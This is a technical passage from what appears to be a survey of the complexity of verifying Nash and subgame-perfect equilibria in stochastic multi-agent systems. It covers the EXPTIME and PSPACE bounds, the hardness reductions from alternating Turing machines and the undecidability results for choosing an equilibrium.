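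The two probabilities depend on exponentially many nodes, but all strategies are fixed while the algorithm computes them. The probability of getting from one node to another in $2^j$ steps is therefore a sum over the possible middle nodes, where each term is the product of two probabilities over $2^{j-1}$ steps. An algorithm can halve the time span repeatedly and remember only one middle node at each level. Rajasekaran and Vardi use a related method, a parallel algorithm for linear equations, and recompute the coefficients instead of storing them. The results can have exponentially many digits, so the algorithm compares them one digit at a time and stores only the position of the current digit.

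### Why this fails for Nash equilibria

Suppose an agent reaches its goal only by pressing a button at both of the first two steps, and its strategy is never to press. Changing either decision alone gains nothing, but changing both reaches the goal with probability 1. The test for subgame-perfect equilibria detects the error after a history in which the agent has pressed once, because pressing again would then reach the goal. A mistake after some history rules out a Nash equilibrium only if the agent can gain from the start by making that history occur.

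The algorithm therefore needs the value of the agent's best plan from the start. Halving the time span no longer works, because the best decisions in the first half depend on the value of each possible middle node, and those values depend on the best decisions in the second half. The known algorithm writes out the whole graph and computes the best values backwards from the last step, which takes exponential time.

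Each action here can lead to several possible states, and a plan must provide for all of them, so the algorithm cannot just guess one successful path as it could in a deterministic system.

### The hardness proof

Rajasekaran and Vardi reduce from alternating Turing machines with $n$ tape cells. The system has $n+1$ agents who take turns. As in the hardness proof for preference automata, each of the first $n$ agents stores one cell in its transducer's memory, and the agent whose cell is under the head makes the machine's next move. In universal states, this agent outputs each of the two possible moves with probability 1/2. In existential states, Agent $n+1$ chooses the move. The first $n$ agents have every state as a goal, so they succeed immediately.

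Agent $n+1$ wants to reach the state *goal*. At the start, it can either begin the simulation, which leads to *goal* if the machine accepts, or go to a state *base*, from which the system moves to *goal* with probability 3/4 at each step and otherwise stays in *base*. In the profile, the agent goes to *base*.

Let $m$ be the number of steps left after this choice.

- From *base*, the run reaches *goal* with probability $1 - 4^{-m}$.
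- If the machine accepts, Agent $n+1$ can choose the existential moves so that every random branch accepts. The simulation then succeeds with probability 1.
- If the machine does not accept, every plan leaves a branch that fails. This branch has probability at least $2^{-m}$, so the simulation succeeds with probability at most $1 - 2^{-m}$.

For $m = 10$, *base* gives about 0.999999, while simulating a machine that does not accept gives at most about 0.999. Agent $n+1$ therefore gains by deviating if and only if the machine accepts. The step limit is exponential in $n$, which is enough for any computation that does not repeat a configuration.

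### Planning against a large random system

Only Agent $n+1$ has anything to gain in this proof. The other $n$ agents have no conflict with it or with one another, so we can treat them as parts of a machine. This leaves a Markov decision process, a random system with a single decision-maker. The transducers describe its exponentially many states compactly. We can change one feature of this setup at a time to see which ones the EXPTIME bound depends on.

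| Change | Complexity of verification |
|---|---|
| None (Nash equilibrium) | EXPTIME-complete |
| All agents but one always succeed | EXPTIME-complete |
| No randomness | PSPACE-complete |
| Step limit polynomial in the input length | PSPACE-complete |
| Subgame-perfect instead of Nash | PSPACE-complete |
| Fixed number of agents | in EXPTIME |

Without randomness, checking a deviation is a path search with a step counter. With a short step limit, a recursion of polynomial depth can try all actions and random outcomes. The hardness proof above gives the matching lower bounds if we restrict the machine. For a short limit, we use alternating polynomial-time machines, which solve exactly the problems in PSPACE, and for the other two rows we use deterministic machines. With a deterministic machine, agent $n+1$ has only its first choice to make, so the two notions of equilibrium coincide. This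 shows that the PSPACE bound for subgame-perfect equilibria is tight, which the paper does not prove.

With a fixed number of agents, we can merge the other agents' transducers into the system, which leaves one agent planning over many steps in a small system. This can also be hard. *On the Complexity of Value Iteration* (Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues, 2018) proves that deciding whether a given action is an optimal first move is EXPTIME-complete, even for reachability goals. The system has too few states to store a tape, so the proof encodes the tape in the digits of the probabilities, which become exponentially long.

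This does not settle verification, which compares the best plan with a given strategy. Suppose the agent can either enter a small system or take a lottery that succeeds with probability $q$, and its strategy is to take the lottery. The strategy is an equilibrium if and only if no plan in the small system succeeds with probability above $q$. Balaji and colleagues left the complexity of such threshold questions open.

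All the evidence suggests that the complexity comes from planning. The additional agents matter in the hardness proof because their memories make the random system large, and none of them responds strategically.

### Checking profiles on infinite runs

Rajasekaran and Vardi ask whether subgame-perfect equilibria remain easier to check without a step limit, and for reachability goals they do. If no single changed decision helps at any node, then by induction no plan can reach the goal within any number of steps with a higher probability than the profile gives. The same holds in the limit, so checking single decisions is still enough. Because the graph has cycles, the linear equations can now have several solutions, but the algorithm can make the solution unique by first assigning probability 0 to all nodes from which the goal is unreachable. The hardness proof for Nash equilibria also carries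 over if the agents who store the tape count the steps of the lottery as well.

With LTL goals, checking a Nash equilibrium is already 2EXPTIME-hard for one agent. In the proof by Hyland and colleagues, the agent can enter a random system that exists in two copies, and at each step it chooses the copy for the next state. Each choice sets the value of a variable in the agent's goal, and the agent makes it without knowing what the system will do later.

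### Whether equilibria exist on infinite runs

If only one agent moves at a time, a Nash equilibrium always exists, as Hyland and colleagues report from earlier work. With simultaneous moves, one also always exists for safety goals, according to *Stochastic Equilibria under Imprecise Deviations in Terminal-Reward Concurrent Games* (2016). Whether one always exists for reachability goals is an open question. A 2004 paper claimed a counterexample with two agents, but Bouyer, Markey and Stan found an error in it.

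The literature disagrees about whether approximate equilibria, in which no agent can gain more than a small $\varepsilon$ by deviating, always exist. Bouyer, Markey and Stan state that they do, even in stationary strategies, which use the same probabilities at every visit to a state. Adalat and colleagues describe their existence for reachability goals as open. Flesch, Thuijsman and Vrieze had already disproved the claim about stationary strategies with a counterexample published in 1997. Three players sit in a circle, and each can stop the game in any round. A player who stops alone gets 1, the next player gets 3 and the last gets 0. If nobody ever stops, all get 0. When stopping probabilities are small, a player is indifferent about stopping only if the next player stops about twice as often as the one after, which cannot hold for all three players. The example carries over to reachability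 goals, because random transitions can turn the rewards into probabilities of reaching a goal. The game does have an equilibrium in which the players take turns stopping with probability 1/2, so it does not settle the question for strategies in general.

### Choosing an equilibrium is undecidable

E-Nash is the problem of deciding whether some equilibrium satisfies a given property, here with probability 1. Hyland and colleagues prove that it is undecidable for LTL goals, even with three agents who take turns and do not randomize. They reduce from the halting problem for programs with two counters, which is undecidable.

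One agent simulates the program. It represents a counter value $m$ by going around a loop $m$ times, which sets a certain probability to $2^{-m}$ for one counter and $3^{-m}$ for the other. In each round, the other two agents can leave the game with a fixed probability of success. A wrong count helps one of them and hurts the other by the same amount, so one of them leaves unless the count is right. There is an equilibrium in which the program never halts if and only if the program runs forever.

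The undecidability does not depend on LTL. Ummels and Wojtczak (2011), in *The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Stochastic Multiplayer Games*, had already shown that it is undecidable whether a chosen player wins with probability 1 in some equilibrium. If every player must win or lose with probability 1, the question can be answered in polynomial time for parity goals with a bounded number of priorities. Bouyer, Markey and Stan prove undecidability even for deterministic systems, with three players who randomize and want to reach certain final states. For goals about long-run averages, Brice notes that the problem is NP-complete if players cannot randomize and undecidable if they can.

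Henzinger and Thejaswini (2026) observe in *Algorithms for Equilibria in Concurrent Stopping Games* that the problem remains undecidable for ten players even in games that end with probability 1 whatever the players do. Such games have no fixed limit on their length, and encoding counters requires exact probabilities.

Approximation makes the problem decidable because very long runs hardly affect the approximate payoffs. If a stopping game has $N$ states that are not final and every transition has probability at least $p$, it continues for more than $kN$ steps with probability at most $(1 - p^N)^k$. An algorithm can therefore let the players follow an equilibrium for a limited number of steps and then switch to memoryless strategies. For ten states, $p = 1/2$, payoffs between −1 and 1 and an error of 0.01, about 61,000 steps are enough. Henzinger and Thejaswini's algorithm takes exponential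 time and is correct whenever the game either has an equilibrium with the required payoffs or has no approximate equilibrium with payoffs close to them. The approximate problem is PSPACE-hard, even if players take turns.
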